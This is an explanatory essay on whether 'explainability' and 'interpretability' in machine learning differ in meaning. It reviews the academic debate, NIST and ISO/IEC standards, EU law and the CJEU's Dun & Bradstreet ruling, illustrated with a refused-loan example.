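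Some reviewers merge the words to avoid excluding relevant work because of its terminology. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) equates them for this reason. The software engineering review describes a difference between them but ignores it when collecting papers. This is a sensible way to find papers, since a search for "explainability" alone would miss some on the same techniques, but it doesn't settle whether the words mean the same thing.

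### Understanding as the common core

The philosophers Beisbart and Räz (2022) make a fuller case in *Philosophy of science at sea*. They find it more natural to identify explainability with interpretability and to define both through understanding. They argue mainly against Erasmus and colleagues, who hold that every network is already explainable and that interpretation makes an existing explanation easier to follow. Beisbart and Räz reply that computer scientists strive for explainability, which suggests that it isn't trivial. They also point out that researchers who want to make a network interpretable are trying to understand the network, and don't seem to have an explanation that needs interpreting.

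The second point describes how researchers talk. Erasmus and colleagues could accept it and still count the network's weights and arithmetic as an explanation, so the dispute is partly about what "explanation" means.

"Understanding" also has more than one sense. Beisbart and Räz distinguish understanding why something happened from understanding a whole subject or thing, which philosophers call objectual understanding. They suggest that interpretability concerns objectual understanding because it includes answers to several sorts of question. A developer with an objectual understanding of the lender's model could say why one applicant scored 40, how the model treats other applicants, and how it handles a combination of facts it has never seen. The refused applicant may need only the first of these answers.

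Their view of truth makes it harder to merge the two concepts. If explanations of black boxes must be wrong somewhere, as Rudin argues, the choice seems to be between explanations that are too complicated to use and explanations that are false. Beisbart and Räz suggest avoiding this choice by requiring explanations to be true but letting people gain some understanding from simplified models that aren't. The formula 90 − 35L − 15D, which gets two of the lender's four scores wrong, would then not explain the scores, but it could still help someone understand the model if they knew where it was wrong. Beisbart and Räz concede that this is controversial, since some philosophers hold that understanding something is basically knowing an explanation of it.

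If they are right, defining explainability through understanding is slightly awkward. A network that people could grasp only through simplified models would count as somewhat explainable, even though nobody had a true explanation of it. This is a reason to distinguish "explanation" from "understanding", whether or not we also distinguish "explainability" from "interpretability". Beisbart and Räz would probably accept either choice about the latter pair, because they say that those two words are not what ultimately matters. Some of the work they consider relevant, on why deep networks do well on new data, uses neither word.

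### Two criticisms that are easy to mistake for this one

The computer scientist Zachary Lipton argued in 2018 that "interpretability" reflects several distinct ideas. According to Beisbart and Räz, he used the word to cover two broad approaches. One, transparency, aims to understand how a model works. The other, post-hoc interpretability, studies how a trained model's outputs depend on its inputs without showing how it works. People also want interpretability for different purposes, such as trusting a model, learning about causes in the world, or checking whether the model will work in other settings.

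Lipton complains that the word "interpretability" already covers too much. Making "explainability" a synonym wouldn't help, because both words would then be equally vague. But his division shows how little the choice of word can matter, since he sorts under "interpretability" roughly what Langer and colleagues sort under "explainability approaches".

The philosopher Maya Krishnan doubts that interpretability is needed to solve the problems people hope to solve with it. *Against Interpretability* (Pedeferri, 2021) summarises her argument. Defining an interpretable system as one that people can understand leaves open what they should understand, which might be the output, the inner workings, or the reasons that would justify the output. A person can understand one of these without understanding the others. For example, a description of the path through a neural network that led to an output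 does not justify the output, just as an account of someone's firing neurons does not justify their answer to a question.

Krishnan adds that people want interpretability for the sake of other goals, such as fairness, and that there may be other ways to achieve those goals. A regulator who suspects the lender of discrimination could compare refusal rates between groups without understanding the model. The same point applies to explainability, so it supports neither side in the dispute about whether the words differ. Krishnan also says she has not made a decisive case for abandoning the concepts.

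Beisbart and Räz think her conclusion comes too quickly, because understanding may be valuable in itself and interpretability, like money, may be useful for many purposes. The comparison with money needs evidence, though, since Haag's synthesis found that explanations added very little to the quality of people's decisions. Explanations may do more for other goals, such as finding faults in a model, but researchers would need to show this for each goal.

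### What a single word can hide

People who want two words reply that using one hides differences that customers and regulators care about. *On the Relationship Between Interpretability and Explainability in Machine Learning* (2023) says that interpretability differs greatly from explaining a model, which means presenting otherwise hidden information to a particular person, often through a simpler version of the model. If both are called "explainability", a lender's customer can't tell whether the lender examined its model directly or used a simpler approximation.

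The word can also leave unclear whether anyone told the applicant anything. *On the risk of confusing interpretability with explicability*, a comment in the journal *AI and Ethics*, argues that neglecting this can make a black box seem easier to understand than a model that experts can actually read. Developers have convenient, partly standardised tools for explaining black boxes, but they lack similar tools for making readable models clear to users.

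These are separate facts, so there are four kinds of lender:

| | The applicant gets reasons | The applicant gets only the decision |
|---|---|---|
| **Staff read the model** | A points table and a letter | A points table in a drawer |
| **Staff approximate the model** | A neural network, LIME and a letter | A neural network, with LIME's results on file |

All four could advertise an "explainable" model. Two words would be enough to distinguish them if everyone used one for the rows and the other for the columns. But Rudin's distinction concerns the rows, while Zhong's is closer to the columns, so a customer would have to know whose definitions the lender had adopted. The lender would be clearer if it said that its staff read the score directly from the model and that every refused applicant gets a letter with the reasons. A lender that says both can treat the two words as synonyms without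 losing anything.

Miller's terms already deal with the columns, because he counts a decision as explained only once someone has explained it to a person. They help less with the rows, because two lenders whose applicants understood their decisions equally well would rank the same on his scale, even if one lender's explanations came from a table and the other's from an approximation that happened to be right.

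### What fifteen specialists said

Authors who propose definitions may not be typical of people who use the words at work. For *Adoption of Explainable Natural Language Processing* (2025), Dhaini, Müller and colleagues interviewed 15 people who work on explaining language-processing systems. They contacted 94 experts, 14 of whom agreed to take part, and found one more through a referral. The participants came from nine countries and had two to ten years of experience. Two researchers attended each video interview, and the team transcribed the conversations and sorted the answers into themes.

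Seven of the 15 participants said that "explainability" and "interpretability" are interchangeable. The others saw a clear distinction. Ten of the 15 associated explainability with a model's outputs and decisions, and ten said that interpretability means understanding the model itself, including its inner workings, regardless of its output.

Only eight people insisted on a distinction, so at least two of the ten who connected interpretability with the model itself must also have said that the words are interchangeable. Those answers may be consistent, since people often use two words for the same thing in conversation but still hear a difference when asked.

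The interviewers asked participants to define the terms and differentiate between them, which may have prompted some to come up with a difference they don't normally observe. They had also sent the questions in advance, so participants could have looked up definitions. For both reasons, the study is better evidence of what specialists can say about the words than of how they use them.

The sample is also very small. Even if Dhaini and colleagues had picked their 15 specialists at random, a result of seven would be consistent with a true share of anywhere from about 21% to 73%. They warn against generalising from their percentages and note that other researchers might have drawn different themes from the same interviews.

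Dhaini and colleagues report that people in industry used simpler and more consistent terms than academics did. This is plausible, since a company needs its staff to understand each other and academics get credit for new distinctions. But the paper gives the number of industry participants as ten in one place and nine in another, and in a group that small, one person's answer can change the comparison. Most participants agreed that common definitions matter. Dhaini and colleagues then used "explainability" for both terms in the rest of the paper.

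### Counting the words in papers

Counts of publications cover many more people but say less about what they mean. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka searched Web of Science, a database of academic publications, for exact phrases. These are their figures for 2024:

| Phrase | Publications in 2024 |
|---|---|
| "Explainable artificial intelligence" | 1,963 |
| "Interpretable machine learning" | 960 |
| "Interpretable artificial intelligence" | 64 |
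| "Mechanistic interpretability" | 23 |

Kowalska and Kwaśnicka conclude that publications on explainable AI clearly outnumber those on interpretable AI. The first and third rows seem to support this, with a ratio of about 31 to one. But that comparison misses most uses of "interpretable", because researchers who prefer the word mostly put it in front of "machine learning". With that phrase, the ratio falls to about two to one.

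The phrases are also partly names, so a paper can mention "explainable artificial intelligence" to name the field and then discuss only models that people can read directly. A search for phrases also can't show how many authors treat the words as synonyms, which requires reading the papers.

Which word a writer uses may depend on their profession. In 2020, *Flexible and Context-Specific AI Explainability* observed that data scientists preferred "interpretability" while most policy documents had come to use "explainability". The paper treats the two as synonyms. If its observation is right, some apparent disagreements about concepts are differences in professional vocabulary.

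### Why one community has its own name

The figure for "mechanistic interpretability" is small because the community that uses the term grew up somewhat apart from the rest of the field. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka trace its history, using a 2024 paper by Saphra and Wiegreffe. The work began with networks that classify images, and researchers published much of it on blogs and forums such as LessWrong, which academic databases don't cover. The term spread after 2020. Its users compared their work to reverse-engineering a compiled program, and wanted to find the steps inside a network rather than just measure how much each input mattered, as LIME does.

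Meanwhile, academics who study language processing had built up their own interpretability research. The two groups' work began to overlap when the mechanistic researchers turned to language models. Some of the academics complained that the newcomers were rediscovering existing methods under new names. The newcomers replied that their detailed accounts of mechanisms gave a deeper understanding of what models do. According to Kowalska and Kwaśnicka, the dispute eventually led both sides to re-examine and combine their methods.

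The complaint had some basis. Probing, for example, trains a simple classifier on a network's internal activity to test whether the activity contains certain information, such as a word's part of speech. Language researchers used probing long before anyone called it mechanistic, but people now often classify it that way. The name "mechanistic" therefore reflects a researcher's community as well as their methods.

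Kowalska and Kwaśnicka regard mechanistic interpretability as a distinctive research programme within explainable AI (XAI), which places a kind of interpretability under explainability. Yet they also contrast mechanistic work with "explainability methods" such as LIME, as if it were outside explainability. They reserve "interpretable AI" for models that are transparent by design and need no post-hoc analysis. Since they classify mechanistic interpretability as post-hoc, their definitions imply that it mostly studies models that aren't interpretable.

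This apparent paradox causes little confusion among specialists, because they treat the phrase as a name. But a newcomer who searches for "interpretability" to find readable credit models will also find a lot of research on language models, whose insides nobody can read.

Although the community has a name of its own, it still uses the word "explanation" and still faces arguments over what counts as one. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues call the texts that their autoencoders produce "explanations", and Šekrst and Geld object, in the title of their reply, that such autoencoders identify without explaining.

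## How standards and law use the two words

Standards bodies and legislators have not settled what explainability and interpretability mean, even though they write for people who have to comply. The US and international standards bodies disagree about whether the two differ, and the EU's laws on automated decisions define neither word.

### "How" and "why" in the US framework

The US standards agency NIST publishes a voluntary guide for organisations that build or use AI, the AI Risk Management Framework. In NIST's *AI Risks and Trustworthiness* (2023), an excerpt from it, explainability is "a representation of the mechanisms underlying AI systems' operation". Interpretability is the "meaning of AI systems' output in the context of their designed functional purposes". NIST adds that explainability can answer how a system made a decision, and interpretability why it did so and what the decision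 means to the user. (The agency is updating the framework, so the wording may change.)

For the refused loan, the "how" is the program's lookup in the points table, and the "why" is closer to what the lender tells the applicant in its letter.

NIST's usage nearly reverses a common one in research. Rudin calls a model interpretable if people can follow its workings, which is roughly what NIST calls explainability. Most of the specialists whom Dhaini and colleagues interviewed used the words similarly to Rudin. A lender that advertised its points table as "interpretable" would be using the word as most of those specialists do, but a customer who relied on NIST's definition would expect something more like the letter.

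### The psychology behind the split

The framework refers readers to the report *Psychological Foundations of Explainability and Interpretability in Artificial Intelligence* (Broniatowski, 2021), which uses fuzzy-trace theory to defend this distinction. According to the theory, people store the same information in several forms at once, including a detailed verbatim copy and a gist, which is a simple version that keeps the meaning. They prefer to decide using the least precise form that still makes a meaningful distinction.

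Suppose two programs sort items into two equally common classes, and one is right 52.4% of the time and the other 26.7%. A novice who assumes that higher is better will choose the first. An expert will see that the first is hardly better than tossing a coin, and that reversing the second program's answers would make it right 73.3% of the time.

Broniatowski defines an interpretation as a gist that relates an output to the system's purpose and the user's goals. An explanation describes the process that produced the output, regardless of what the output means to the person making the decision. When a car's "check engine" light comes on, the explanation might be that the car's software detected an irregular fuel flow, and the interpretation is that the driver should take the car to a mechanic.

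His main example is a program that recommends rejecting an application to rent a home. An analyst could explain the recommendation by putting the applicant's data into the program's equation and showing that the result falls below the threshold. Interpreting it would mean pointing out that the applicant has no rental history, so the applicant knows what to do next.

The example also shows how hard it is to separate interpretation from explanation. Broniatowski says that a person asked to explain the rejection might answer that the applicant has no rental history, so the same fact serves as both. The lender's letter is just as hard to classify, because it includes both the fact that determined the decision and what that fact means for the applicant.

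The psychological research is a good reason to give some people the gist and others the details. It is a weaker reason to use these particular words for them, since someone could accept all the experiments and still call the gist an "explanation". The theory is also about how information is held in people's minds, and one person can hold both the gist and the details at once. Broniatowski accepts that whether a result is interpretable depends on the user, so a developer can't establish it by examining only the model.

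### Four principles from the same agency

NIST's reports don't keep to the distinction. *Four Principles of Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Phillips, Hahn and colleagues, 2021) uses "self-interpretable" for models that a person can read directly, such as decision trees, so that the model itself is the explanation. This is much closer to Rudin's usage, although Broniatowski co-wrote the report only five months after his earlier one for the agency. The framework recommends both reports in the same sentence.

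The four principles are more useful than the terminology:

- **Explanation:** the system delivers or contains evidence or reasons for its outputs or processes.
- **Meaningful:** the intended recipients can understand the explanation.
- **Explanation accuracy:** the explanation correctly reflects the reason for the output or the system's process.
- **Knowledge limits:** the system operates only under the conditions it was designed for, and only when it is confident enough in its output.

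Phillips and colleagues deliberately set no standard of quality in the first principle, so a letter that gives false reasons or an unreadable formula would still count as an explanation. They therefore use accuracy and understanding to judge how good an explanation is, not whether something counts as an explanation.

They also separate the accuracy of an explanation from the accuracy of the decision. A lender could wrongly refuse a reliable borrower and still correctly describe how its model reached that decision.

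The knowledge limits principle is mostly about when a system should answer at all. In one example, someone gives a bird identification program a picture of an apple, and it replies that it can't find a bird. That reply also explains why it doesn't name a species. Similarly, if the lender couldn't establish an applicant's income, its program should decline to give a score and report that the income is missing.

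### One concept in the international standard

The international standards organisations ISO and IEC have moved towards a single concept. Their 2022 vocabulary standard, 22989, defines explainability as a property that lets an AI system express the important factors behind its results in a way people can understand. In September 2025, they published TS 6254 (ISO/IEC, 2025), a technical specification with both "explainability" and "interpretability" in its title. It newly defines explainability as a property that "enables a given human audience to comprehend the reasons for the system's behaviour".

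The change matters for readable models. A points table fits the 2022 wording awkwardly because it doesn't express anything until somebody reads it, but it fits the 2025 wording well if its audience can read it. A note to the definition confirms that explainability methods include ways of enabling people to interpret a system as well as ways of producing explanations.

TS 6254 has "interpretability" in its title but does not define it separately. ISO/IEC acknowledge that some people use "interpretability" for what ISO/IEC call "explainability", and use "explainability" for something else. They do not adopt this distinction because researchers use the terms inconsistently, and organisations need guidance on complying with legal requirements whichever word a regulator uses.

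They do define "intrinsic interpretability" as the property of a model that holds its criteria and decision process in an intelligible form, and add that a structure of millions of parameters usually doesn't qualify. Their "intrinsic interpretability" is therefore close to what Rudin means by "interpretability" alone.

They also distinguish an explanation, which is the result of expressing reasons in a way that people can understand, from an interpretation, which is the result of a person understanding those reasons. The applicant's understanding of the letter would be an interpretation, and so would an analyst's understanding of the points table, even if nobody had explained it. Zhong distinguishes explaining from interpreting in much the same way.

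The reasons can be a rationale, which is what the system based its decision on, or a justification, which is information that would be enough to choose the decision, whether or not that information affected the system. This definition of an explanation is lenient enough to include even the clerk who blames a low income for every refusal without looking at the model. ISO/IEC also accept that an explanation for end users can put being easy to understand ahead of being faithful to the system's inner workings.

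| Document | Explainability | Interpretability | Does an explanation have to reflect the real process? |
|---|---|---|---|
| NIST, AI Risk Management Framework | Mechanisms: "how" | Meaning of the output: "why" | By implication, since it represents the mechanisms |
| Broniatowski | Describing the process behind an output | Relating an output to purposes and goals | Yes |
| Phillips and colleagues | Supplying evidence or reasons | Used for models that people can read | Only to be accurate |
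| ISO/IEC, TS 6254 | Enabling an audience to comprehend reasons | The same concept, unless "intrinsic" comes before it | No, a justification is enough |

All four documents connect explaining with a particular audience, and none limits "explainability" to techniques that analysts apply to black boxes. An organisation could adopt any of the four and still follow Langer and colleagues' definition of an explainability approach, but its choice would affect whether the lender's table counts as interpretable and whether the clerk has explained anything.

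### The wording of EU law

Three EU provisions are relevant to an applicant like ours. One is in the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) and two are in the AI Act. Most of the AI Act's obligations apply to uses of AI that it classes as high-risk.

| Provision | Who has the duty | Who benefits | What they are owed | When it applies to credit scoring |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GDPR, Article 15(1)(h) | The organisation in control of the data | The person the data concern | "Meaningful information about the logic involved" in an automated decision | Since 25 May 2018 |
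| AI Act, Article 13 | The provider, usually the developer | The deployer, such as a lender | A system transparent enough for the deployer to interpret its output and use it appropriately, with instructions | From 2 December 2027 |
| AI Act, Article 86 | The deployer | A person whom the decision significantly and adversely affects | Clear and meaningful explanations of the AI system's role and the main elements of the decision | Probably since 2 August 2026 |

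A regulation amending the AI Act came into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* says the regulation postpones the obligations in the first three sections of the Act's chapter on high-risk systems. Article 13 is in one of those sections. The National Law Review lists credit assessment among the uses whose date moved to December 2027, so developers of credit models don't yet have to comply with Article 13.

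Article 86 is in a different chapter, so the Act's general starting date of 2 August 2026 seems to apply. But the article covers only high-risk systems, and the rules for classifying systems as high-risk are in a postponed section. A lender could argue that no credit model is legally high-risk until those rules apply. An applicant could reply that Article 86 refers to a list in the Act's third annex, which already includes credit scoring. The applicant's reading seems more natural, but the lender's is arguable.

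The GDPR provision is aimed at decisions based solely on automated processing, while Article 86 also covers decisions a person makes with the help of a high-risk system's output, such as a loan officer's. Article 86 applies only where EU law doesn't already provide the same right. It requires an explanation of the system's role in the decision, but doesn't explicitly require one of the logic behind its output.

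### A refused phone contract

"Meaningful information about the logic involved" could mean a formula, a list of data or a sentence in plain words. In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (case C-203/22, judgment of 27 February 2025), a case very like the refused loan, the EU's Court of Justice (CJEU) had to decide what the phrase requires.

A mobile phone operator in Austria refused a €10-a-month contract to a customer whom the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet found that she wasn't creditworthy. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to give her meaningful information about the logic behind the assessment. The agency went to court, arguing that trade secrets protected it from having to tell her more.

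The agency lost in 2019. The Austrian court found that CK couldn't understand from the agency's account how it had arrived at her score. The agency had told her that it gave certain socio-demographic data equal weight. It provided nothing further after the judgment, and the city authority responsible for enforcement decided that the agency had already done enough.

CK challenged that decision before an administrative court in Vienna, which appointed an expert to determine what the agency had to disclose to her. The expert concluded that the agency had to disclose at least the data about her, the mathematical formula, the value it had assigned to her for each factor, and the intervals within which different data received the same value. To let her check this information, the agency would also have to list scores it had calculated by the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

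CK had good reason to want a check, because the information she received included a score showing very good credit standing, while the actual profiling had treated her as unable to afford €10 a month.

The Vienna court asked the CJEU what makes information "meaningful", whether CK had to be able to verify it, and what should happen if the information contained trade secrets or other people's data. The CJEU said the main issue was whether a person can demand an exhaustive explanation of the procedure and principles that an organisation actually applied to their data.

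### Why a formula is not enough

The CJEU began with the GDPR's wording, which differs between languages. The information must be "useful" in the Dutch and Portuguese versions and "relevant" in the Romanian version, while the Spanish and Polish words put more emphasis on its importance. The English "meaningful" and its German equivalent can suggest both that the information is intelligible and that it has some value. The court treated these meanings as complementary and concluded that the right covers all relevant information about the procedure and principles by which an automated system uses personal data to reach a result.

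A formula contains the whole procedure, but that alone doesn't make it a good answer, because another article of the GDPR requires organisations to communicate in a concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form. The right is also meant to let people express their view of an automated decision and contest it, which they can't do effectively without understanding the reasons for the decision. The court therefore found that the GDPR gives them a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the mechanism works and of its result.

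Handing over a complex formula is not enough to satisfy that right, and neither is a detailed description of every step. More detail, the obvious remedy for an unreadable formula, would have given CK more to read but might not have made it any clearer what to dispute.

According to the CJEU's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), a press release about the judgment, the information an organisation provides must let the person understand which of their data it used and how. One suitable way may be to tell them how far a change in the data would have changed the result. The court offers this counterfactual information as an example, not a requirement.

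The lender's letter already contains some of this information. To be safer, the lender should add that its model used only income and debt, that both lowered the score, and the income the lender had on record. The applicant could then spot an error in the data, which would be the most promising ground for a challenge.

An applicant who received only the lender's formula, 90 − 40L − 20D + 10LD, would still need to know what the letters stood for and what the pass mark was, even though the formula might seem too simple to count as complex. A table of the four scores with two sentences of guidance would probably be acceptable, because the court objects to information that people can't use, and some people can use a small table.

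### Extraction, delivery and addressee in the ruling

The requirements correspond closely to the parts of an explainability approach.

| Part | What the court requires | What would fail at the lender |
|---|---|---|
| Extraction | The procedure and principles actually applied to the person's data | A plausible reason from a clerk who never looked at the model |
| Delivery | A concise, transparent, intelligible and easily accessible form | The bare formula, or hundreds of pages on every step |
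| Addressee | The person the decision concerns, who needs to be able to contest it | A technical file that only developers can use |

The words "actually applied" make the ruling stricter than TS 6254 about where the reasons come from. Under TS 6254, a justification that would have been enough for a refusal counts as an explanation, but it doesn't meet the court's standard if the system worked in some other way. An organisation that follows TS 6254 should therefore give rationales to the people its decisions affect.

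The same words create a risk for lenders that explain a neural network with an approximation, since the approximation can be wrong about how much a fact mattered. The ruling neither forbids such methods nor requires a readable model. A lender can determine how a different income would have changed the result by running its model again, even if the model is opaque.

The court's standard for understanding is less strict than that of Köhl and colleagues, whose definition requires an explanation to make people understand. The organisation has to provide information that enables the person to understand, but nobody has to test whether CK did. This requirement resembles Chazette and colleagues' wording, and it is probably the most that a law can require of a company that writes to thousands of people it does not know.

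The credit agency had to provide the explanation in the case, although the phone company had refused the contract. In an earlier case about the German agency SCHUFA, the court had held that calculating a score can itself be an automated decision if another company relies heavily on the score. The rule makes sense for obtaining an explanation, because a phone company that buys only a score may be unable to find out how the agency produced it.

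A serious weakness of a short account in plain words is that the person who receives it usually can't check it. CK had already received information that seemed to be false. The court's answer on trade secrets helps in part. If an organisation believes that the information contains trade secrets or protected data about other people, it must give that information to the supervisory authority or a court, which then decides how much the person may see. The authority or court has more expertise than the person and may see more of the information. A national law can't exclude access as a rule whenever a trade secret is at stake, as Austria's did.

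### Whether a duty ever depends on the word

None of these legal duties depends on whether a lender calls its model explainable or interpretable. The GDPR provision uses neither word. The American rule on credit refusals that Broniatowski quotes requires creditors to disclose the "principal reasons" for a refusal and to describe accurately the factors they "actually considered or scored". A lender must do this even if it advertises its model as interpretable.

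The AI Act contains the strongest evidence for a legal distinction between the two words, but it defines neither. Article 13 is about enabling deployers to "interpret" a system's output, while Article 86 gives affected people "explanations". However, Article 13 also requires instructions to cover, where applicable, the system's capacity to provide information relevant to explaining its output, so it uses both verbs for the same output and the same deployer.

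It would also be risky to base an argument on the difference between the English verbs "interpret" and "explain", because EU law is equally authoritative in 24 languages. When the language versions of "meaningful" differed, the CJEU combined their senses and then relied heavily on the right's purpose. It would probably treat "interpret" and "explain" the same way, and ask what a deployer needs to use a score properly, or what an applicant needs to challenge a refusal.

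Article 13 requires that deployers be able to interpret the output, not the model itself, so its use of "interpret" doesn't imply Rudin's recommendation either. A developer could use a neural network and still comply if the lender's staff could tell from the instructions what a score of 40 means, how reliable it is and when to disregard it.

The word chosen can still create a duty if two companies write it into a contract. Suppose a bank orders an "interpretable" credit model under a contract that uses NIST's definition. The supplier could deliver a neural network with a clear account of what each score means, and the bank would have little ground to complain. If the contract instead required "intrinsic interpretability" as ISO/IEC define it, the supplier would have to deliver a model that people can read.
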